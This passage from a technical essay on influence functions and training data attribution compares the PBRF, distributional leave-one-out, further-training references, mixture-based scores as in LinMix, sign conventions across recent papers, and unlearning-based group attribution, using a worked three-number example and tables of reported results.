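| Linearisation error | Follow a straight line from the trained model | 1.5 |
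| Solver error | Approximate the inverse Hessian | 1.5 (exact here) |

The warm-start gap is zero here because this loss has only one minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. A neural network's loss has many minima, and the one training reaches depends on where it starts.

The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding $\lambda$ to the curvature has the same effect as adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathcal{D}}\rVert^2$ to the training objective, which keeps the new model close to the old one.

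The non-convergence gap arises because training stopped early. If we continue training without the 9, $t$ falls from 3 to 1.5. Finishing training with the 9 included would have raised $t$ by 1, so the removal accounts for a fall of 2.5. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance and replace the objective with one for which the current model is already optimal.

In this example the final estimate equals the retrained value only because the changes along the way, $0$, $+\tfrac12$, $-1$ and $+\tfrac12$, happen to cancel. Agreement with retraining on a single example is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is sound.

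Bae and colleagues call warm start, proximity and non-convergence "gaps" because each changes the question being asked about influence. In the terms used here, a gap changes the counterfactual training process and therefore the estimand. Linearisation and the solver affect only the estimator, so they introduce error. The label fits damping, the source of the proximity gap, a little less well. People add damping to make the Hessian invertible, and few of them would have chosen to ask how a model responds when there is a penalty on moving its parameters.

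### The proximal Bregman response function

With all three gaps accepted, the remaining estimand is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $f(\theta, x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, the PBRF is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta_{\mathcal{D}},x_i)\big) \;+\; \epsilon\,\ell(z_k;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathcal{D}}\rVert^2.$$

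The first term keeps predictions on the training data near their current values. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the loss on example $i$ rises above its tangent at the current prediction. It is zero when the prediction stays the same. For half the squared error, it is half the squared distance between the new and old predictions, which doesn't depend on the true label. For squared error and for cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers and language models), minimizing this term amounts to training on the model's own current predictions instead of the labels.

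The second term adds weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on example $k$. For removal, $\epsilon$ is $-1/n$, so the term decreases as that loss increases. The third term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters themselves close to their trained values. The PBRF for removal is therefore a model with a higher loss on example $k$ that has otherwise changed as little as possible.

To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues trained a network on all the data, picked 20 training examples at random, and ran every version of the process for each one. Retraining from scratch started from the original starting parameters, followed the original batch order for the length of the original run, and then continued for 50% more passes through the data. The versions that started from the trained network ran for only the extra 50%. The size of each part is the average distance between the two networks'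 outputs on the training data.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Fully connected network, concrete strength | 0.08 | <0.01 | 0.08 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Fully connected network, clothing photos | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | <0.01 | 0.31 |
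| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 13.40 | <0.01 | 0.12 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

Outputs have different scales in different tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In the neural networks, most of the distance comes from the gaps, though some individual gaps are smaller than individual errors. AlexNet's proximity gap, for example, was smaller than its solver error. The transformer, the only language model in the set, had the largest errors, but they made up only about a twentieth of the total in its row. It was tiny by current standards, so the table is weak evidence of how large the errors are in a modern language model.

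A second comparison used the change in loss on test images of handwritten digits. Across five networks, the linear correlation between influence estimates and retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The correlation ranged from −0.28 to 0.51 for retraining from the trained model, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the PBRF. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more. For LeNet, the linear correlation was 0.93 but the rank correlation was only 0.52, which suggests that the estimates captured a few large effects better than the order of the small ones.

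Bae and colleagues also varied the training conditions for one of the networks. Longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap, and wider networks had smaller linearisation errors. More damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. A researcher can therefore make an influence function look more accurate by raising $\lambda$, which brings the estimand closer to the trained model and makes it easier to estimate.

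### Whether the local answer is worth having

The most obvious complaint about the PBRF is that nobody trains a model this way. Wei and colleagues object that its objective is non-standard and tailored to be close to influence functions. It is somewhat circular to defend an estimator by constructing the quantity it estimates well. The high correlations show that the linear approximation and the solver work, but not that anyone needs the quantity they estimate.

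The PBRF is also a strange way to represent a document's absence, because it describes a model that learned the document and then got worse at it rather than one that never saw it. Suppose the document taught the model a word that appears in many other training examples. The first term of the objective penalizes changes to the predictions on those examples, so the model keeps much of what the document taught. A developer who wants to know what the model would be like without the document has a good reason to prefer retraining.

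A small change of weight stays close to the existing model, whereas retraining from scratch produces a different network and continuing an unfinished run changes predictions for reasons unrelated to the example. Someone who wants to know which examples the current model is sensitive to may not care about either change. For unfinished models, Bae and colleagues even suggest that influence functions are arguably more useful than LOO retraining.

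*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* also argues that the usual applications don't depend on exact retraining. In one test, 10% of a set of handwritten digits were given random labels, and the examples were ranked by self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. Inspecting the top 20% of the PBRF's ranking uncovered over 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions also did much better than random inspection. This is good evidence that the scores are useful for cleaning data. But the only other baseline was random inspection, so the test doesn't show that scores based on a small change of weight work better than scores based on removal, even for this purpose.

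A more modest defence is that the scores can suggest hypotheses for retraining to test, even if they don't measure the effect of removing training data. Grosse and colleagues found that training passages had much less influence on a statement when they mentioned the same two things in the opposite order. This suggested that a language model trained on "A is B" would not learn "B is A", and later training experiments confirmed it.

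A further experiment by Bae and colleagues weakens the charge of circularity. They trained each finished network further in two separate runs, one on all the data and one without the example, and took the difference. Both runs used the ordinary training loss, with no Bregman divergence. On four datasets, the difference had a linear correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence estimates, compared with 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. The run without the example, with nothing subtracted, gave only 0.05 to 0.44. Influence functions therefore track a fairly natural quantity once the effect of longer training is subtracted, though they track the PBRF better.

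### Shifts in the average over training runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* keeps the effect of retraining as the goal, but treats the result as a distribution of models, because runs on the same data produce different models. An example's influence is how removing it changes the distribution of the measured behaviour, for instance its mean or variance.

From this point of view, a poor match with one retraining run is to be expected, and the paper calls leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". Suppose removing an example shifts the average behaviour by a tenth of the typical spread between runs. Even with 200 runs on each dataset, the random error in the difference between the two averages is as large as the shift. With a single run on each, the shift is too small to detect.

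This conclusion is based on the small experiment from the previous section, which used a network that predicts the strength of concrete. In individual runs, the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples were almost uncorrelated. Averaging both over more random seeds raised the correlation, which approached 90% with hundreds of seeds. The full-data and retrained models used independent seeds, so the result didn't depend on matching individual runs.

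The predictions came from unrolled differentiation, not influence functions, but a theorem connects the two. If the step sizes shrink suitably and training settles into a local minimum, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function, plus a component along directions in which the loss is completely flat. The theorem doesn't need a convex loss, although it has other technical conditions. One can therefore approximate a model retrained without the example by training on all the data and shifting the resulting parameters by $\tfrac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})$, using a generalised inverse if some directions are flat. Repeating this for many runs approximates the distribution of retrained models.

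In a test on the concrete data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the predictions. Together the two experiments make it plausible that influence functions can recover average leave-one-out effects, but they don't test this directly, and both used very small models.

The formula also follows from a second theorem, without unrolling. The theorem assumes the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which a model becomes exponentially less likely as its loss rises. In the limit where probability concentrates at the lowest loss, the influence function gives the best small shift from the old distribution to the new one.

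On this account, some of the warm-start gap may be noise that would average out over more runs, rather than a difference between the two questions. Bae and colleagues retrained only once for each removed example. They kept the starting parameters and the early batch order fixed, but a small change in the data can still lead a network to a different minimum. The non-convergence gap is harder to explain away, because the theorem assumes that training has settled. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also warns that influence functions may struggle with models that have not converged.

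Looking at whole distributions also reveals effects that don't show up in the average. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing a different point barely shifted it but made predictions vary much more between runs. Ranking data by these two kinds of influence can give almost unrelated results. In experiments that retrained models without random subsets of the data, the top tenth of subsets by change in mean and the top tenth by change in variance shared 8% of their members on the concrete data and 11% on handwritten digits, close to the 10% expected by chance.

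The evidence on whether influence functions can predict changes in variance is mixed. In one paper's demonstration on handwritten digits, influence functions identified examples whose removal made separate runs agree more closely. In a wider comparison in the same paper, only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance well.

### Further training as the reference

Wei and colleagues note that someone who downloads a model usually gets the final parameters but not the training code, the checkpoints or the means to repeat the training. They argue that in this case we can't measure what an example contributed, but we can still measure how sensitive the final model is to it now. They propose further training as the reference for this sensitivity.

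The procedure resembles Bae and colleagues' two-way comparison, with averaging added. It trains the final model further on all the data, trains another copy without example $k$, and repeats both over random batch orders $\xi$. In the sign convention used here, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\,B(q;\theta_{\text{further, all data}}) - B(q;\theta_{\text{further, without }k})\,\big].$$

Subtracting the two results adjusts for the effect of training longer, and averaging removes the effect of any particular batch order. Unlike the PBRF, this reference uses the ordinary training loss.

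Wei and colleagues used four tabular datasets, the CIFAR-10 photo dataset and SST-2, a set of film-review snippets labeled positive or negative. They left out 100 training examples one at a time from each tabular dataset and 50 from each of the other two, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. For the text model alone, this took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors. They then compared the results with the scores from eight gradient-based methods using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of scores have the same pattern regardless of scale.

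Gradient similarity gave some of the closest matches after a little further training, but the match weakened as training continued. Influence functions with iterative solvers declined less with longer training but never did as well as gradient similarity at its best. This is roughly what one would expect if the gradient describes the first step and the Hessian describes how later steps change direction. All methods did considerably worse on photos and text than on tabular data, so the theoretical link to further training doesn't guarantee a good approximation.

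Averaging over more seeds improved the agreement in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20. For the two regression datasets, Wei and colleagues also compared the gradient-based scores with leave-one-out retraining from scratch and found almost no relationship. That result fits Bae and colleagues' view that the gradient-based methods estimate something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining, but noise in the retraining results could also explain it.

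They tested the reference itself by flipping 20% of the labels among the examples they left out. On the film reviews, the scores from one pass of further training separated flipped from unflipped examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On two of the tabular datasets, the AUC was 0.758 and 0.627. Sensitivity to an example is therefore related to bad labels, but how strongly varies greatly with the data.

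On some datasets, subtracting the full-data run left an offset that changed from one pass to the next. For their main results, Wei and colleagues instead subtracted the average over all the leave-one-out runs. This makes the comparison steadier, but a score of zero then means that the example matters as much as the average example in the sample, rather than that it has no effect.

The length of further training is also still an open choice. The effect may be too small to measure after too little training, but after too much, the result may no longer describe the original model.

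Their derivation also yields a correction for unfinished models. The standard formula uses the example's gradient at the current parameters, while the corrected one approximately uses the gradient the example would have after more training on the full dataset. In the three-number model stopped at $t = 3$, the standard formula without damping gives the example 9 an influence of 6. Further training would raise $t$ to 4, where the gradient on 9 is −5, so the corrected influence is 5, the same as for the finished model. Existing methods omit the correction because it requires extra computation.

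### When the scores of a group don't add up

Suppose we give the same extra weight to every example in a group $G$. The derivation goes through as before, except that the sum of the group's gradients replaces the single gradient:

$$\left.\frac{dB}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = \sum_{k\in G}\big(-\nabla_\theta B^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z_k)\big).$$

For an infinitesimal change of weight, the influence of a group is exactly the sum of its members' influences, because derivatives are linear. That sum only approximates the effect of removing the group, and the approximation can be poor.

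In the fully trained three-number model at $t = 4$, the straight-line estimates for removing 9 and 3 are −1.67 and +0.33, which add up to −1.33. Removing both leaves only the number 0, so the true change is −4. The estimates use the original curvature, but the two removed points supplied two thirds of it. Dividing −1.33 by the remaining third gives the true change of −4. Bae and colleagues saw the same kind of problem in a neural network, where the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more data.

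A sum can also hide differences between the scores in a group. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) warn that a total near zero may come from examples that all matter little or from strong influences in opposite directions. A pair of examples with scores +1 and −1 sums to zero, and so does a pair with scores +10 and −10. For a chosen query, Choi and colleagues measure the spread as half the variance of the members' scores, which is 0.5 for the first pair and 50 for the second.

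The sum can still be accurate when the spread is large, since opposing influences may really cancel when the whole group is removed. But in their experiments, the sum tended to be less accurate for groups with a larger spread. They stress that the spread alone doesn't limit how large the error can be.

To improve the estimate, they use the members' separate effects on the parameters:

1. Estimate how each member would move the parameters.
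2. Sort members with similar movements into clusters and add up the movements within each cluster. At this stage the clusters still sum to the ordinary group estimate.
3. Give each cluster its own adjustable weight, and choose all the weights together using an objective that includes the curvature of the group's own losses.

In the three-number example, one cluster is enough because the curvature term gives it a weight of 3, which turns the estimate of −1.33 into the exact −4. In a model with many parameters, a single weight could only lengthen or shorten the group's overall movement. Using several clusters can also change the relative sizes of opposing movements within the group.

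Choi and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression and two neural networks for images. For each share of the data they removed, they drew 100 random groups and predicted the change in loss on 100 queries. Their method predicted the changes better than the plain sum. They compared the predictions with the PBRF, re-optimised for each group, so the improvement is in predicting the local effect on an existing model. The experiments don't show whether the same correction would help predict the effect of retraining without a group of similar examples, such as everything by one author.

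## The case for shifting the data distribution, and what the sign of a score means

The influence function used in machine learning gives one example more weight without reducing the weight of the others, so the total weight of the training data goes up. People who assemble training sets can rarely do this, because they have a fixed budget of text or computing time, and adding one document means leaving out others. Hampel's earlier definition, from 1974, fits this situation better because it holds the total weight fixed.

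### Mixing one distribution into another

Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data, $Q$ another distribution, and $T(P)$ whatever we compute from the data, such as the measured behaviour of the trained model. The influence of $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{IF}(Q) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon Q\big) - T(P)}{\epsilon}.$$

An example drawn from the mixture comes from $Q$ with probability $\epsilon$ and from $P$ otherwise. $P$ gives each of the $n$ training examples a share of $1/n$. If $Q$ contains only example $k$, the share of $k$ grows by almost $\epsilon$, and every other share shrinks from $1/n$ to $(1-\epsilon)/n$.

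$Q$ can also be a whole source, such as all the pages of one website. The derivative is linear in $Q$, so the source's score is the average of its pages' scores. Mixing the training set into itself changes nothing, so the training set as a whole scores zero, and the scores of its examples average to zero. A positive score therefore means that giving an example a larger share of the data, and everything else a smaller share, raises the behaviour.

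One reason to score sources is that a single example may have too little effect to matter. In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue that removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change a model detectably, and that stable or privacy-preserving training is meant to ensure that it doesn't. However, they compute a group's influence score by summing over its members, so a source can get a large score just because it contains many examples. Hampel's definition gives the average over the members instead.

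Statisticians mostly use the derivative to study robustness. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (Öllerer, Croux and Alfons, 2015) shows that a single outlier can change the estimated coefficients of a squared-error regression by an arbitrarily large amount, even with a penalty on large coefficients.

*A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) gives a reason unrelated to budgets for preferring the mixture. Some training losses don't have a separate term for each example. In Cox regression, a standard model of how long patients survive, the term for a patient who dies compares that patient with everyone still at risk, so one patient can appear in many terms. The patient therefore has no loss of their own to give extra weight to, but one can still change the patient's share of the data. The paper replaces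 the limit with a finite difference. In tests on survival analysis, network data and search ranking, its scores closely matched leave-one-out retraining and took up to a thousand times less time to compute.

### Scoring sources by their share of the budget

The clearest use of mixtures is in pretraining, where developers divide a corpus into domains, for instance by topic, and decide what share of the training text each should supply. A common approach is to train many small models on random mixes, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mix, and choose the mix with the best prediction. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, treat the fitted formula as data attribution, with domains in place of examples. Their method has five steps:

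1. Cap each domain's share so that the final model never has to see the same text twice.
2. Take the domains in random order and fill each to its cap until the budget runs out. Build a second mix from the same order reversed, so that domains missing from one mix tend to appear in the other.
3. Train a small model on each mix and measure its performance $y$.
4. Fit $y \approx \sum_k \beta_k \pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of domain $k$.
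5. Subtract the average coefficient from every $\beta_k$, so that a positive value means better than the average domain.

Earlier methods draw mixes from a distribution centred near the corpus's natural proportions. With 288 domains, these mixes differed so little that every formula's predictions had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the measured results. With the new sampling, a linear formula fitted to 30-million-parameter models ranked the results of 100-million-parameter models almost correctly, with a correlation of at least 0.95. A billion-parameter model trained on the chosen mix scored 51.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method and 43.6% for the natural proportions. With only 24 domains the advantage was small, and because Baniecki and colleagues trained each final model once, small differences there could be noise.

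These coefficients are closely related to Hampel's scores but measure something somewhat different. Each small model either gets a domain up to its cap or (with at most one exception per mix) goes without it, so a coefficient summarises the effects of large changes over many mixes, much as a datamodel does, rather than the rate of change at the current mix.

Hampel's score and *LinMix* also have different zero points. If performance were linear in the shares, Hampel's score for domain $k$ would be $\beta_k - \sum_j \pi_j \beta_j$, which subtracts an average weighted by the current shares. *LinMix* subtracts the unweighted average over domains. When one domain supplies most of the corpus, another domain's coefficient can easily lie above one average and below the other, so its two scores have opposite signs.

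This matters because the sign can decide which text the model is trained on. Baniecki and colleagues study a version of the objective in which more text from the same domain brings diminishing returns. They prove that the best mix then includes every domain with a positive coefficient and no others, provided the caps on the positive domains leave room for the whole budget. For HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, this version kept eight of the 24 topics, including health, food and games. Subtracting a different average might have changed which topics were kept. The plain linear version doesn't have this problem, because the shares always sum to one and adding a constant to every coefficient therefore can't change which mix is best.

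For the same amount of text, the other sixteen topics were worth less for commonsense than the average topic, but the cut doesn't mean they are bad for it. A developer with a larger budget and no more text from the good topics might still want them.

*DUET* (2025) combines the two kinds of weight. It searches over the proportions of different domains, but within each domain it uses ordinary influence functions, which measure the effect of extra weight, to decide which documents to sample more often. Sampling one document more often means sampling others less often, and the influence scores don't account for this displacement. Whether that is a mistake depends on how far these scores can differ from scores that do account for it.

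### The difference is one constant per query

Suppose training minimises the average loss $J(\theta)$ plus a fixed penalty $R(\theta)$ on large parameters, and let $H$ now be the Hessian of both together. Moving a share $\epsilon$ of the data onto example $k$ changes the objective to

$$(1-\epsilon)\,J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z_k;\theta) + R(\theta).$$

Extra weight would have left the first term as $J(\theta)$. Apart from that, the derivation of the influence function goes through as before, and the result is

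$$\text{mixture score} \;=\; -\nabla B^\top H^{-1}\big(\nabla \ell(z_k) - \nabla J\big) \;=\; \text{upweighting score} \;+\; \nabla B^\top H^{-1}\nabla J.$$

The mixture subtracts the average training gradient $\nabla J$ from the example's gradient. The extra term at the end doesn't involve $k$, so for a given query it shifts every example's score by the same amount, which is the negative of the mean upweighting score over the training set. Subtracting that mean from the upweighting scores therefore gives the mixture scores.

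Adding weight to example $k$ increases both $k$'s share of the data and the total weight of the data. The mixture score keeps only the effect of the change in share, because the constant removes the effect of the larger total. That removed effect is what would happen if every example became slightly heavier together.

In a fully trained model without a penalty, that effect is zero, because multiplying the whole objective by a positive number doesn't move its minimum. Deng and colleagues prove that the two definitions then agree up to a constant factor. They don't agree when there is a penalty, because giving the data more weight makes the penalty relatively weaker. The formula that Öllerer and colleagues derive for penalised regression shows the subtraction explicitly, though they don't compare it with adding weight.

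The three-number model shows how this can affect a score's sign. Adding the penalty $\tfrac12 t^2$ to the average loss over 0, 3 and 9 makes the gradient of the objective $(t-4) + t$, so the minimum moves from $t = 4$ to $t = 2$, and the Hessian is 2. The measured behaviour is again $t$.

| Example | Gradient of its loss at $t=2$ | Upweighting score | Mixture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
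| 3 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −7 | +3.5 | +2.5 |
| Average | −2 | +1 | 0 |

Öllerer and colleagues' formula for ridge regression, which uses a squared penalty, gives the same mixture scores when every input is 1 and their penalty constant is ½.

The example 3 has a positive score in one column and a negative score in the other, and both are correct. An extra pull towards 3 raises $t$ because 3 is larger than the model's current value of 2. But 3 is smaller than the data's mean of 4, so giving it a larger share of the data lowers the mean, which also lowers $t$.

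### Two ways to remove an example

Retraining doesn't settle which sign is right, because there are two ways to retrain without the 3. Removing it raises $t$ to 2.25 if the loss is averaged over the two remaining examples, whose mean is 4.5, but lowers $t$ to 1.8 if the code still divides by three.

Averaging over the remaining examples is a mixture with $\epsilon = -\tfrac12$, which reduces the share of 3 to zero and raises the shares of 0 and 9 from a third to a half. Continuing to divide by three is a change of weight with $\epsilon = -\tfrac13$, which leaves the weights of 0 and 9 unchanged. "Remove the example and retrain" is therefore ambiguous for any model with a penalty, and most neural networks have one in the form of weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero throughout training. A software default may determine which version is used without anyone noticing. The same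 choice arises within a batch when removing a passage leaves seven of eight. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives the other passages slightly more weight.

Early stopping has the same effect as a penalty. When training ends after a fixed number of steps, giving the data more weight makes the steps larger, so the model gets further. In the two-step run that stopped at $t = 3$, following the derivative through both steps gives the example 3 an upweighting score of +1.25 and a mixture score of −0.75. Wei and colleagues also stop their further training after a fixed time. When they subtracted the average over their leave-one-out runs, they moved the zero of their scores to nearly the same place.

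### What the constant changes

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking for a single query. The constant also cancels whenever one piece of data replaces another. Replacing a little of the 0 with the 3 raises $t$ at a rate of 1.5 in either column. *Concave Statistical Utility Maximization Bandits via Influence-Function Gradients* (2026) uses the general form of this fact to adjust the shares of several fixed sources. The changes in the shares must sum to zero, so the constant drops out.

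A constant shift in the scores can change the result of a rule that depends on their sign or size. If the aim is to raise $t$, deleting every example with a negative score removes only the 0 under upweighting, but both the 0 and the 3 under mixture. A group's summed score includes the constant once for each member, so groups of different sizes can change order. In a regularised model, Li and colleagues found that giving examples a tiny extra weight and removing them exactly produced almost identical rankings, but the signs matched for only 78% of examples. A constant shift would produce this pattern.

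A ranking by self-influence can change too, because each example is then its own query and gets its own constant. In the model above, extra weight on the 3 changes its own loss at a rate of −0.5, as one would expect of an example that the model trains on harder. But the mixture score is +0.5. A larger share for the 3 moves $t$ down from 2, further away from 3, so the model gets worse at the very example it sees more of. (In an unregularised model at its minimum this can't happen.)

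The mixture score suits a dataset builder with a fixed budget, but it is a strange measure of whether a document contributed anything. Adding many excellent documents raises the average and so lowers every other document's score, even though those documents may be as useful as before. Unless all the scores are zero, some must be negative, even if nothing in the dataset is harmful. Hampel's definition also assumes that new data displace everything else in proportion. A builder who would instead cut one source to make room should compare that source's score with the new source's.

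The mixture score is still a derivative, so it measures only the effect of a tiny change in the examples' shares. The lasso, a penalty proportional to the size of each coefficient, sets small coefficients to exactly zero. Öllerer and colleagues show that when this happens in a regression with one input, every example has an influence of zero. For example, the mean of 0, 3 and 9 is 4, so a lasso with a penalty constant of 5 holds $t$ at 0, and a tiny change in shares doesn't move it. But deleting the 0 raises the mean to 6 and gives $t = 1$. A mixture score of zero here means only that the change in shares was too small to overcome the penalty.

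### What a positive score means

Switching the perturbation from extra weight to a mixture reverses the signs of some scores. Recent papers also use different sign conventions, and changing the convention reverses every sign.

Much of the variation comes from what people want the scores for. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) look for bad labels, so they give a positive score to examples that raise the loss on a test case and call them harmful. They relabelled a fifth of the 9s in a handwritten-digit dataset as 4s and scored the training images against the test images the model got wrong. Almost 90% of the relabelled images scored above 0.5, compared with 0.4% of the others. A fixed threshold like this depends on the zero point as well as the ranking. *DUET* looks for good training data, so a high score there means that an example reduces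 the loss.

Other papers start from removing an example. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* subtracts the behaviour with the example from the behaviour without it, so a positive score means removal raises the behaviour. Ley and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. In Li and colleagues' work, the sign depends on the intervention. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which scores demonstrations for training robots, avoids the ambiguity by defining separate scores for excluding a demonstration, giving it more weight and adding a new one.

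Some papers change their sign convention partway through. In *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions*, Grens, Simões and colleagues (2026) work on models for a European space telescope that will study the atmospheres of distant planets. No one will know the true answers during the mission, so they can't compute a loss on new observations and instead measure influence on the prediction. When they describe influence on the loss, a positive score means that including the example raises the loss. For the prediction, they drop the minus sign from the formula, so a positive score means that removing the example raises the prediction. They call the change "purely interpretational", which is true of the mathematics, but a reader who applies the first interpretation to the second score will get the direction of every effect backwards.

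*TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict from a table of labelled examples supplied with the question, without further training. It defines three scores for an example, and their signs differ. The first is the rise in loss when the example is removed from the table, so helpful examples have positive scores. The second is the standard influence function, which is negative for helpful examples. The paper describes it as an estimate of the first score "up to a factor", but that factor is negative. The final score includes another minus sign, which makes helpful examples positive again. The paper cleans a table by deleting the examples with the lowest final scores. Doing the same with the standard influence function would delete the most helpful examples.

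The table sorts these scores by what a positive value means. The last column shows whether to keep or flip the sign to match the convention used here when $B$ is the quantity named in the second column.

| Work | Score | A positive value means | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Influence on the query loss | More weight raises the loss | Keep |
| *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* | Leave-one-out effect on a utility | Removal raises the utility | Flip |
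| Li and colleagues | Effect of a chosen intervention on any behaviour | The intervention raises the behaviour | Keep for extra weight, flip for removal |
| Agia and colleagues | Effect of exclusion on performance | Exclusion raises performance | Flip |
| Agia and colleagues | Effect of extra weight or of adding on performance | The extra data raise performance | Keep |
| Ley and colleagues | Leave-one-out effect on the prediction | The example's presence raises the prediction | Keep |
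| Ley and colleagues | Influence formula for the query loss | More weight lowers the loss | Flip |
| Grens and colleagues | Influence on the query loss | More weight raises the loss | Keep |
| Grens and colleagues | Influence on the prediction | Removal raises the prediction | Flip |
| Benihaddadene and colleagues | Leave-one-out effect on the query loss | Removal raises the loss | Flip |
| Benihaddadene and colleagues | Standard influence function for the query loss | More weight raises the loss | Keep |
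| Benihaddadene and colleagues | Final score for the query loss | More weight lowers the loss | Flip |

The two entries for Ley and colleagues differ because their influence formula omits the usual minus sign, even though they introduce influence functions as approximations to the leave-one-out score.

*Concept Influence* has a similar gap between formula and use. It scores fine-tuning data by their effect on how strongly a model's internal state points in a direction associated with a trait, such as malice. The general formula has the minus sign and the formula for traits doesn't, which implies that the data with the highest scores suppress the trait. In the experiments, removing those data and retraining weakened the trait, so a high score actually marked data that strengthen it. In a case like this, the retraining result is better evidence of the sign convention than the printed formula.

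### Converting a score

To convert a score to the convention used here, write out what a positive value means as a sentence of the form "more (or less) weight on this example raises (or lowers) $B$". Removal counts as less weight, and so does gradient ascent on the example's loss. Then:

1. Flip the sign if the sentence has "less".
2. Flip it if the sentence has "lowers". If both apply, the two flips cancel.
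3. Before comparing sizes, put the scores on the same scale. An influence function for extra weight in an average loss needs dividing by $n$ to estimate the effect of one whole example.
4. Before comparing signs between upweighting and mixture scores, subtract from each upweighting score the average for that query over the whole training set. To go the other way, one needs to know the constant, because the mixture scores no longer contain it.

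For the domain coefficients in *LinMix*, Baniecki and colleagues reverse the sign of any metric for which lower is better, so a positive coefficient always means a better domain. If $B$ is the loss, its sign needs flipping.

When a paper's formulas and explanations disagree, scoring a training example against its own loss usually reveals the sign convention. Near a minimum, giving an example slightly more weight lowers its own loss, so the converted score should be negative. The self-influence in *TICDA*, for example, is a squared error times a factor that is never negative, so it comes out positive and its sign needs flipping. This check is reliable only for upweighting scores. A mixture score can correctly be positive, as it was for the 3, which scored +0.5 for its own loss.

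## The case for editing the trained model or the example

Removal, extra weight and mixtures all change how much an example counts in training. Unlearning changes the trained model instead, and rewriting changes the example's content but keeps its full weight.

Unlearning can score training data in two directions. One can unlearn the training data:

1. Copy the trained model.
2. Train the copy further so that it loses what the model learned from one example or group.
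3. Measure how much the behaviour on the query has changed.

Or one can unlearn the output:

1. Copy the trained model.
2. Train the copy further so that it gets worse at producing the output in question.
3. Compute the loss of both models on every training example. The examples whose loss rises most get the highest scores.

Unlearning the training data requires a new model for each group, but these models can be reused for any number of queries. If we unlearn the output instead, we need a new model for each query, though we can use it to score every training example.

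Like influence functions, both directions describe the model that exists, and they take much less compute than retraining. Unlearning the training data can treat a whole group at once, which avoids summing individual scores that may not add up to the group's effect. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) argues that unlearning is the natural tool for attribution to groups, because what a model would do without some data is already a question about removing data.

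### Unlearning a group

GUDA scores groups of training images for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It measures the ELBO, a computable lower bound on the log probability that the model gives to a generated image. A group's score is the ELBO under the original model minus the ELBO after unlearning the group. A positive score means that the group makes the image more probable, so the sign needs no conversion. Murata and colleagues use unlearning only to estimate the score that retraining without the group would give.

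The unlearning loss has two terms. The forget term trains the model to turn a noisy image from the unwanted group into similar images from the other groups. The exact form of this term is equivalent to training on the remaining data alone, but GUDA uses a version that needs less computation because it considers only the ten nearest images. The preservation term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the remaining data.

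To test the method on CIFAR-10, Murata and colleagues trained one model on all ten classes of photos and ten more models that each lacked one class. They generated 2,048 pictures with the full model. For each picture, they checked whether a method and retraining identified the same class as most influential.

| Method | Agreement on the top class | Rank correlation over all classes | Total time |
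|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 0.265 | 2 hours |
| DAS (a gradient-based method) | 71.6% | 0.267 | 35 hours |
| Image similarity | 66.2% | 0.246 | Under a minute |
| Retraining | – | – | 208 hours |

GUDA's lead over DAS is only about one percentage point, and no method ranks the less influential classes well. GUDA's speed is a clearer advantage, since it took about a hundredth of the time of retraining. Image similarity does surprisingly well for a method that doesn't use the model, probably because the most influential class for a picture of a horse is usually the horse class.

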